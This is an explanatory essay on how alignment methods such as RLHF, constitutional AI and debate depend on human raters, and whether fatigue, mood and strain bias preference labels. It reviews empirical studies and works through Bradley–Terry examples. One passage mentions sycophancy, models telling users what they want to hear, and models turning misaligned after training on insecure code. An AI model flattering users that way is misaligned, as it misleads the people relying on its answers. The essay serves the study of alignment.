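# How alignment methods depend on human raters, and whether corrections for fatigue and mood generalise

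## Where human judgement enters AI training

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems behave as people want. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, most of this work comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, whether a helpful answer or a harmful one. Developers therefore train it further on a signal of which outputs are better, which originally comes from human judgements.

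Alignment training starts with people because nobody knows how to write the goal down in full. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't settle whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is fair. People often can. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on language-model training that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

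Three families of alignment methods use human judgement. In preference learning, people compare responses. In constitutional methods, people write principles and a model applies them. In debate, a person judges an argument between two AI systems. A rater is anyone whose judgement of AI outputs is used to train or evaluate a model. Raters are mostly people at work, and they may be tired, stressed or in a bad mood while judging. This temporary condition is called rater state. If it changes a rater's judgement, it can also affect the trained model. Because each method uses human judgement at a different point, a correction that works in one may have no effect in another.

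### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference learning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. This record is called a preference label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual setting as paid annotation inside managed production systems, often with crowdworkers or contractors. According to Lambert, the developer buys the labels from a vendor, and the two agree on detailed instructions that outsiders normally never see. OpenAI did release its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in 2022. They explain how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

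The way a question is asked affects how raters answer. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. Nearly every developer then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which gives a slight preference the same label as a certain one.

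Training itself has three stages. First the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on a curated set of good responses. Next comes the reward model, a second model that learns from the preference labels to give any response a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

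P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably raters' choices follow the difference in scores. If A scores one point more than B and β is 1, the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. At β = 3 the same gap gives 0.95, and at β = 0 the probability is 0.5 whatever the scores. Lambert writes the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1. This often makes no difference, because doubling β while halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, comparisons alone cannot show whether the responses are close in quality or the raters are unreliable.

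A training program fits the reward model by computing, for each label, the probability that the model's current scores give to the rater's choice, then adjusting the model to raise that probability. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B, and the adjustment is stronger in the second case. Over many labels, the predicted rates come to match the observed ones, so if raters prefer A to B in 73 cases out of 100, A's score settles about one point above B's. The model also has to score responses that no rater has seen, which it does by generalising from those they have.

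In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started from. No rater takes part in this stage. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* puts the human feedback behind InstructGPT at about 50,000 comparisons and the training at about 300,000 episodes, or about six per comparison. These are old figures for an early model, but they show how raters' judgements can affect the scoring of many responses that no rater saw.

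The formula depends on the rater having a stable score to report, which Lambert doubts. He argues that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular on complicated material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model reduces all of this to one number, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the effects of the interface, and the third stage then optimises hard against that number.

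### Who judges what in constitutional methods and debate

A constitution is a written set of principles that an AI model applies when it critiques or compares responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which gave the method its name, had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful prompts, using principles drawn at random from a list of 16. An AI judge, a model that labels responses in place of a human rater, then compared 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness, each by one principle from a second list of 16. People still judged helpfulness, in 135,296 comparisons, and a single reward model learned from both sets of labels. Crowdworkers also made about 18,000 comparisons between the finished models.

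*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge reads the transcript. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that decision determines a zero-sum reward. In some versions, the human answers only a leaf question, a small question whose answer settles the dispute.

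| Method | What people judge | How many judgements | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Which of two responses is better | About 50,000 comparisons for InstructGPT | Before policy training, to fit the reward model |
| Constitutional AI, in the version of Bai and colleagues | Which of two responses is more helpful; for harmlessness, people write principles instead | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, none for harmlessness | Principles before any training; comparisons before policy training, to fit the reward model |
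| Debate | Which debater was more truthful and useful | One verdict per debate; no settled total | During policy training, as the reward |

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable. A preference label applies directly to one pair of responses, whereas each of the 16 comparison principles guided about 11,400 AI judgements on average. The figure for debate is unknown. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system by any method of learning from people would take thousands to tens of thousands of participants and millions to tens of millions of short interactions.

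### Random, systematic and shared error

Numbers of this size suggest a comforting thought, that individual lapses will wash out. Whether they do depends on the kind of error.

Random error differs from judgement to judgement, so averaging reduces it. If an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and each rater typically misses by a point in either direction, the average of 100 raters is typically off by only about a tenth of a point, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters.

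Now suppose that all 100 score the answer at the end of a long day, and that tiredness takes half a point off every score. The average lands near 5.5. With 10,000 equally tired raters it still lands near 5.5, and it looks more precise. That is systematic error: it leans the same way across judgements and survives averaging. (Had the raters compared two answers, this particular error would have cancelled, since both would have lost the half point. A tiredness that made them favour the shorter answer would not cancel.)

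Shared error is the error that several raters make together because they work under the same conditions. Suppose the 100 raters work in ten shifts of ten, with no general tiredness, and each shift has its own good or bad day that moves all ten scores together, typically by half a point up or down. The average is now off by about 0.19, nearly twice as much as with independent raters. Adding people to the same ten shifts can never bring the error below about 0.16; that would take more shifts. If all ten shifts had the same bad day, the error would be systematic as well as shared. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who never influence one another can still produce a systematic error if the same condition is common among them and pushes their judgements the same way.

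Where averaging across raters works, it can improve accuracy enough to mislead researchers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters to compare people working alone with people working with AI help. On one set of factual questions, leftover data from an earlier round gave the unaided group about 7.3 answers per question, against about 3.2 for the aided groups. Each group's answer was its most common one, so the extra votes alone made the unaided group look better and reversed the apparent effect of AI help until the team removed the leftover data. For example, if each rater is right 60% of the time on a two-way question and errs independently, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three raters and 71% with seven.

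Majority voting improves judgement that is slightly better than chance and worsens judgement that is slightly worse than chance. Irving and Askell note this consequence of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority votes. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of seven is right 29% of the time.

Replacing people with models does not remove shared error. Shi and colleagues measured how much different judges' errors overlapped on the same questions, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical errors). Two AI models from different developers scored 0.60, and human panels paired with a model scored 0.41. Some of this overlap occurs because some questions are hard for everyone, so the figures do not isolate a common flaw. Still, a second model was a less independent check than a few people were.

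Debate may produce few human judgements to average. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), debate and similar protocols assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts will probably continue to disagree on some subtasks of hard research questions.

### Alignment as a human problem

All three methods rely on people whose errors may or may not cancel out. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 preprint, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere argue that alignment is therefore "largely, a human problem", and that the cognitive and social sciences have a major part in solving it. They add that human judgements enter at every stage, from curating data and learning preferences to auditing systems and monitoring them in use, yet researchers have hardly examined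 the psychology of those judgements. They name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context; people hold different values and argue over them; they can pay attention to only so much output; they have a limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise; and they struggle to check work beyond their own expertise. Fatigue and mood would mainly affect bias and attention.

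The word "largely" is open to argument. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal that shares three authors with the preprint, gives examples on both sides. It cites sycophancy, where models tell users what they want to hear, and says that well-known distortions in human choice contaminate the feedback used to train today's systems. But it also cites the finding that training a model on examples of insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. Better raters would not obviously have prevented this, since it concerns how models generalise. The safer reading is that human judgement is a necessary and under-studied part of the problem. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* takes roughly this line. It lists idiosyncratic assumptions, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in training signals, and raises the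 question of how to design the rating process around them.

The agenda credits the initial thinking behind its list of problems to Irving and Askell, who made much of this case in February 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving is also an author of the AISI preprint. They gave several reasons why people will not reliably answer questions about what is better or worse: bias, missing knowledge, limited capacity to think a problem through, and answers that are correct only within a particular community. Language models could not yet hold a real debate, so they proposed studying the human side immediately, with people playing the AI debaters. When they announced the paper, they said OpenAI was already starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

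Irving and Askell's own trials of debate were informal. In one, two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who could check only one pixel. The honest player usually won. In another, on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar. In a later trial the judge could ask questions, and every judge who read the transcript picked the honest side. Irving and Askell drew no statistics from these trials. They guessed that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability, so that it succeeds above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

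They left seven questions for social scientists:

1. How good are people as judges without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training improve it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best?
6. Would restrictions on the debaters make judging easier?
7. Do groups judge better than individuals?

The list does not include rater state. The sixth question comes closest, because it concerns whether people judge calm, factual exchanges better or worse than ones designed to stir strong emotion.

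Irving and Askell wanted to start early partly because they expected knowledge of how people perform under one method to hold, in part, for others: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They cited no experiment to support this belief. It is most plausible for facts about people, such as how judgement changes over a long shift. A correction also has to fit the form the judgement takes, and adding half a point back to a tired rater's score has no obvious equivalent for a written principle or a verdict on a debate.

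## What fatigue and mood do to a rater's judgements

A correction for tiredness or mood has to identify the errors that tiredness or mood caused. This is difficult because a preference label records only which answer the rater chose. A tired rater, a strict one and one who never read the answers can all produce the same label.

### What counts as rater state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe rater state, the temporary condition a rater is in while judging, as an "internal configuration" that covers emotion, attention and self-regulation. A tired rater may still choose as they would when rested. The state affects the label only if the same rater, given the same two responses and instructions, would choose differently once the condition had passed.

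This comparison separates rater state from several things that resemble it. A rater trait, such as strictness or expertise, lasts from one day to the next. Honest disagreement occurs between people who would each repeat their own choice. A careless rater chooses without reading at any hour. Carelessness is common in paid online work. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a comparison of four crowdwork platforms in which about half the participants failed at least one attention check, a question with an obvious answer that tests whether a person is reading. On the worst platform, 72.9% failed at least one. A failed check does not show why the person stopped reading, so some of these participants may have been exhausted.

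The layout of a task can also change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. In another version, with the questions in a different order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. These differences could have arisen even if the annotators' fatigue and mood were the same in both versions.

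Finally, a rater may be inconsistent even when rested and calm, because they have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on political surveys, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. They may give a quite different answer when asked again months later.

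| Why a label differs | Example | The same rater judges the same pair again, rested and calm |
|---|---|---|
| Rater state | Late in a shift, a rater picks the shorter answer | Goes back to the longer answer |
| Rater trait | A rater always marks down a casual tone | Same label |
| Honest disagreement | Two raters weigh kindness and bluntness differently | Each repeats their own label |
| Carelessness | A rater clicks without reading | Either label |
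| Task design | The interface asks about offence first | Same label, unless the interface changes |
| No settled view | A rater has no opinion on which greeting is better | Either label |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk build three narrower terms on the idea:

- A **rater state shift** is a systematic change in a rater's state during annotation. Working conditions and wider pressures shape it, and it lasts.
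- A **rater state confound** occurs when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the response.
- **Correlated rater state bias** is the result when such confounds bias the learned reward signal and also go together across raters.

One bad afternoon is rater state but not a rater state shift, because it doesn't last. A shift that never changes a label is not a confound. All three terms are part of a hypothesis by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who offer no data from raters and make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

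### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a rater grows stricter over a month because practice has taught them to spot weak arguments. A week's holiday would not undo this drift in their labels, so it is not rater state under the definition above. Practice and fatigue are easy to confuse because both build up over the same hours. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite studies in which crowdworkers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per label fell and then levelled off. In their own analysis, they dropped the last tweets labelled by the people who labelled most, to keep fatigue out of the results. Adjusting the later labels to match the early ones could remove what the raters had learned.

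A rest does not always show whether strain or practice changed a rater's judgements, though, because the shift Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe lasts. The effects of months of either would persist after a weekend off. Moving the rater to different material would be more informative, since strain from distressing content should ease while skill should remain.

A rater who has spent the morning on messages from bereaved people may begin to favour warmer answers. This condition is rater state because it will pass, but it does not necessarily cause an error. Warmer answers may really be better for bereaved users, and distress may have helped the rater notice this. The label then reflects both the rater's state and a sound judgement of quality, which the definition of a confound does not allow for. A partial test is whether the rater also starts to prefer effusive answers to unrelated questions,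 such as ones about tax returns. If so, the emotion is affecting judgements to which it has no relevance. If the preference is limited to grief messages, someone has to compare the labels with an outside standard, such as what bereaved people or clinicians think of the same answers on reflection.

Hurry causes a different problem. A rater with 40 seconds per comparison might reliably pick the more confident answer, but reliably pick the more careful one if given five minutes. If the developer collects every label at 40 seconds, the data won't show that the time limit affected the choice. Calling the quick choice an error means treating the slow one as the reference. That is usually reasonable, but the labels don't establish which choice is right, so the developer has to decide, in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's words, "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment". A developer who wants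 the first impressions of ordinary users might prefer the quick choice.

A claim about how a rater's state affects their labels needs a reference condition, such as being rested and having enough time. The effect is the difference between the label the rater gave and the label they would have given in that condition.

### Two kinds of change

That difference can take two forms. Raters may become less consistent, so that their choices follow quality less closely, or their choices may shift towards one kind of response. The Bradley–Terry model can express both. Let A be the shorter of two answers, and add a term b for any lean towards short answers:

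P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × (r(A) − r(B)) + b)))

A rested rater with β = 1 and b = 0 picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is one point. If fatigue halves β, the rate drops to 62%, whichever answer is shorter. If fatigue leaves β unchanged but raises b to 0.5, the rater picks the better answer 82% of the time when it is shorter and 62% when it is longer.

When short and long answers are better equally often, the leaning rater is right 72% of the time overall, almost the same as the rested one. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would notice the loss of consistency but miss the shift. This matters for much of the evidence below, because researchers usually track accuracy and agreement.

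### Tired judges, nurses and volunteers

The best-known evidence that tired people judge differently comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and colleagues proposed that judges worn down by a series of hard decisions fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner in prison.

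Critics offered other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard noted the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last in a session. In 2016 Glöckner used simulations to show that part of the drop would appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, say the main claim in this debate is that the original estimate was too large. They mention one unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later court studies with mixed results.

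Similar claims exist in other professions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, of which 13 concern healthcare, five financial analysis and two the courts. In one of the financial studies, which used 605,835 earnings forecasts, analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. Andersson and colleagues object that most such research analyses existing records without a plan fixed in advance. "Fatigue" can mean hours worked, cases seen or time of day, and almost any change in decisions can count as its effect, so a researcher who looks long enough will probably find a pattern.

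Andersson and colleagues' own study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they had access to the data. It covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-point scale. Calls went to nurses in an order close to random, so nobody could save the difficult callers for later. In the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped, the study compared nurses finishing the morning shift with nurses who had just arrived. The morning group had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, against 0.6 hours and about four calls for the others. The study also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it.

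Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give the rating they personally used most often for a given type of complaint, and that they would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe. They found neither effect. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as under the predicted effect.

This is stronger evidence than the parole study because the calls were comparable and the analysis was fixed beforehand. However, the team inferred the nurses' fatigue from their hours and did not ask how tired they felt. They designed the tests to detect a change of about ten percentage points, half the size of one that an earlier study had reported at an orthopaedic clinic, and could have missed a much smaller change. When the team simply plotted the pilot ratings by time of day, they found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue, but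 different patients call at different times. An audit of preference labels could be misled in the same way.

The theory behind decision fatigue has less support than the idea that people get tired. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces it to Roy Baumeister's strength model, in which each decision uses up a limited supply of self-control. Psychologists call the resulting weakness ego depletion. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. For Hagger and colleagues' *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people. Some participants did a demanding letter-spotting task and others an easy version, then everyone did a second task that required concentration. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is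 indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of the theory replied that the first task had not demanded the right kind of self-control. A further test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, led by Baumeister's collaborator Kathleen Vohs and published in 2021, found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

These experiments lasted minutes, so they can't show how an eight-hour shift affects raters. They do undermine the argument that raters must get worse with each comparison because every choice uses up a limited mental reserve.

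The evidence that vigilance declines over time is stronger. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Many later experiments have found the same decline in other monotonous tasks with rare targets. The closest equivalent in AI training is probably looking for the occasional false statement in a long series of fluent answers. A rater who misses one gives the flawed answer too much credit. If confident, polished answers contain more of the errors that are hard to spot, declining vigilance would bias ratings towards those answers. This bias is a hypothesis, since the dial experiments did not test preferences.

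### Mood as information

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base part of their case on the feelings-as-information theory, which holds that people judge how good something is partly by how good they feel. In the classic demonstration, *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people discount a mood once they notice its cause.

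Larger studies have not supported the original effect. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared the weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable link. *The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being* (Yap et al., 2017) reports nine replications with samples of 118 to 401 people. Most produced no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than in the earlier research.

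Judging your whole life is also very different from comparing two answers about a recipe. A good mood that raises both scores equally cancels out, like the tiredness that took half a point off every score. Mood affects a preference label only if it changes which qualities appeal to the rater, for instance by making a joke in one answer seem charming or irritating.

Some annotators believe their mood affects their labels. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with crowdworkers who label misogynistic tweets. One worker said that on a day when the world seemed too sensitive they might choose "non-hate speech", and added, "It could be my mood, something I read, [or] just how I feel". This is one person's account of what might happen, with no labels to check it against, so it is mainly useful for suggesting where to look for an effect. Whether a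 tweet is hateful is a matter of degree, and the worker sees one tweet at a time, so there is no comparison with another tweet to cancel out the effect of mood.

### Long labelling jobs

The largest study of annotators over time found hardly any decline in accuracy. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. The study focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, about five to seven hours' work, and compared their accuracy when they started and when they stopped.

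| Task | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The finding of stable quality holds, but it doesn't show that raters don't tire. Mechanical Turk workers can stop whenever they like, and Hata and colleagues suggest that tired ones may do just that. In one of their experiments, workers could see their score and needed 96% to get their work accepted, and 200 of the 267 stopped once they had fallen below that score. Those who stayed did not become more careful, and their accuracy was about the same as in groups with a 70% threshold. Long-serving workers are therefore a selected group, unlike people on mandatory shifts. Hata and colleagues cite US Air Force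 research in which airmen's mental performance kept falling during such shifts.

Their measure also has limits. It tracks progress from a worker's first task to their last, often weeks apart, so a bad final hour each evening would be averaged out. It also counts an answer as correct if it agreed with the majority of three workers. Preference labels have no comparable standard, but this one worked well for factual questions about images. It matched the researchers' own verdicts in 98.2% of the cases they checked, and new workers six months later agreed with it 99.3% of the time.

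Workers checked answers about 25% faster by the end. Their image descriptions became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82.4% to 78.4%, and about 7% of describers began using stock sentences that fit almost any picture. Accuracy stayed high because those sentences were still true.

A much smaller study points the other way. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native Setswana-speaking students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the final batches, though the increase was clear for only two students and weak for the third. Runs of five or more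 became common in the batches where agreement dropped most. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of "autopilot" labelling.

Runs of identical labels could be a sign of fatigue, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Given the mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets in the finished dataset, random order alone would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. With only two equally common labels, the average would be 2. A later batch with fewer positive tweets would therefore have longer runs even if nobody was tired. A tired student who called every doubtful tweet neutral would also produce longer runs, so run lengths alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

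Scheduling is another possible explanation. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The students took increasingly long to finish the later batches, which fell in the weeks of tests and deadlines, and in the last batch the gap between their labels averaged more than 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases the same way. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking. The software hid their labels from one another but couldn't stop them from talking. Fatigue, standards and scheduling all changed together here, and the data don't separate their effects. Disagreement on individual tweets was not associated with labelling speed or tweet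 length.

If having similar energy levels makes raters agree, high agreement is not proof of good labels, because three equally exhausted raters may agree closely.

There is almost no evidence that raters tire after a particular time, such as an hour. Henley and Piorkowski (2024) state in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Their study compared a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet, using ten employees of a technology company. Each person labelled for 25 minutes with each tool, so nobody labelled for an hour. They reported results on mental effort, speed and ease of use, but did not measure fatigue. Every participant completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first, which Henley and Piorkowski attribute to learning. The closest they came to evidence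 of fatigue was one participant's remark that the spreadsheet hurts your eyes after a while. The study is therefore a poor basis for limiting raters' shifts to an hour.

### Ratings of AI responses

Most of the research above concerns tweets and photographs, but Ghafouri and colleagues studied people's ratings of AI systems, using two published datasets. In one, PRISM, people score AI responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

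In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user types "Hello" and the model offers to help. The gap averaged 35 points across these 44 cases, but this is not a typical error because Ghafouri and colleagues had selected the cases for being inconsistent. They attributed 25 of the cases to non-attitudes, 14 to views made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

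Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure fatigue or mood, and none of these categories covers either. They classify an inconsistency mainly by content, and treat it as a non-attitude if the exchange gives nobody a reason to care, so a person who scored "Hello" at 10 on a bad day and 100 on a good one would be put in that category too. In their other dataset, PluriHarms, raters' demographic, political, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent. This makes inconsistency less likely to be a trait of the rater. It could still come from the rater's state, such as fatigue or mood, but the result doesn't show that it does.

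*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) directly measures decline during preference labelling. It proposes a new way to record preferences that leaves room for hesitation. Three groups of five annotators compared responses side by side, using either the usual two-way choice, a five-point scale or the new format. The paper reports that quality fell significantly less over long sessions with the new format than with the two-way choice, which would mean that quality did fall under the usual method. But with five people per group, a couple of tired or unmotivated individuals could account for the difference, and the researchers were testing their own proposal. The result also concerns the format of the question as much as the condition of the rater.

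### Less consistent, or shifted in one direction?

Hidden repeats, items that an annotator sees twice without being told, can help to distinguish inconsistency from a shift in the annotator's judgement. Labels change in both directions if the annotator is inconsistent, but mostly in one direction if their judgement has shifted. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers on language technology, is a rare example of the use of hidden repeats. Two annotators labelled passages, with "annoying" among the options, and each saw 80 repeats. One kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67.

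The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, as would be expected from inconsistency without a bias in either direction. The second changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Two changes are too few to mean much, but this person's overall rate of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 also rose, from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next. They labelled the batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch, whereas fatigue that builds up over a session would have changed the rate within a batch. The jump between days could reflect a change of mood, a revised standard, or the influence of the analysis of the first batch, which took place between the two.

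Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive judgements. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and those with above-average inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that pattern may be arithmetic. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 or above has no room to contradict themselves by 15 points, so consistent raters will tend to have higher averages. The comparison is also between different people, so it doesn't show that anyone becomes more permissive when they are tired, distracted or upset. A shift caused by rater state would have to appear within the same person's ratings.

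Sequence effects push ratings in a direction that depends on what the rater saw before. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. It also cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Each Estonian annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so the effects would have shifted different texts for different people, and averaging would remove much of the error. If a vendor sent everyone the same block of furious complaints before a block of ordinary ones, all the raters' scores would shift in the same direction.

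The evidence clearly shows that raters are often inconsistent, including when they rate AI responses. Fatigue plausibly makes this worse when the work is long, compulsory or monotonous, and the Setswana study is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The evidence that fatigue or mood pushes raters in a common direction is weak. The parole study, the most dramatic example, has credible rival explanations, and the nurses showed no such shift. None of the annotation studies measured the annotators' fatigue or mood, so any link between these and changes in labels is an inference.

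### Strain and working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress will come to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings and validate them unconditionally, and that this preference will grow with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires each rater's labels over time and a record of what they have seen, which only vendors and developers hold.

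Strain is well documented, but mostly in related jobs, and direct evidence is limited for people who rank AI responses by preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research and press reports on content moderators, who remove harmful posts from online platforms, and on safety labellers, who mark harmful material for AI training. Both groups describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive content, high daily volumes, little mental health support, insecure contracts and pressure to keep working while distressed. Reports on the wider data industry also describe low pay, with vendors billing clients far more than workers receive.

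One crowdworker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* said that they would normally just keep going with a task, but that with hate speech they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. A freelance crowdworker can take these breaks, but someone with a quota in a managed team may not be able to. This is one reason to be careful about applying Hata and colleagues' stable results to the large annotation vendors.

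Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers who also do safety labelling may still be strained when they rank preferences, and preference work may itself include distressing prompts about suicide, abuse or violence. Public sources rarely show how many people do both jobs or what any rater saw before a given comparison. Even if they did, a rater's distress would not prove that their judgement had changed, because a distressed person can still choose the better answer.

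A controlled experiment could settle part of this by comparing the same raters' choices in neutral conditions and under induced stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose such an experiment but caution that it would need ethical review because it could harm people who have been through trauma.

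## How rater errors pass through preference learning

Fatigue may make raters less consistent or push them towards one kind of answer. In either case, the reward model learns from a mixture of rested and fatigued judgements. The Bradley–Terry model gives the mixture's effect on the reward model's scores, and a second formula gives the effect on the language model. Nobody has measured the quantities in these calculations for real raters, so the results are worked examples.

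### Less consistent raters

In the earlier example, with a true score gap of one point, rested raters (β = 1) picked the better response 73.1% of the time and tired raters (β = 0.5) picked it 62.2% of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the better response wins 67.7% of the comparisons. The reward model does not know about the two groups. It looks for the single score gap that would produce a win rate of 67.7% at β = 1:

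fitted gap = ln(0.677 / 0.323) = 0.74

The better response still leads, but by about a quarter less than it should. Tired mistakes can go either way, and averaging removes the scatter they cause, but the average win rate is still closer to 50% than it would be with rested raters. Collecting more labels won't fix this, since even ten million from the same mixture would only give a more precise estimate of the same 67.7% win rate.

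Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would do little harm, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary and developers can compensate by optimising more strongly during reinforcement learning. In this example the shrinkage is already slightly uneven, since a true gap of 3 becomes 2.04, a loss of about a third. It becomes much more uneven if raters see certain kinds of prompt when they are tired.

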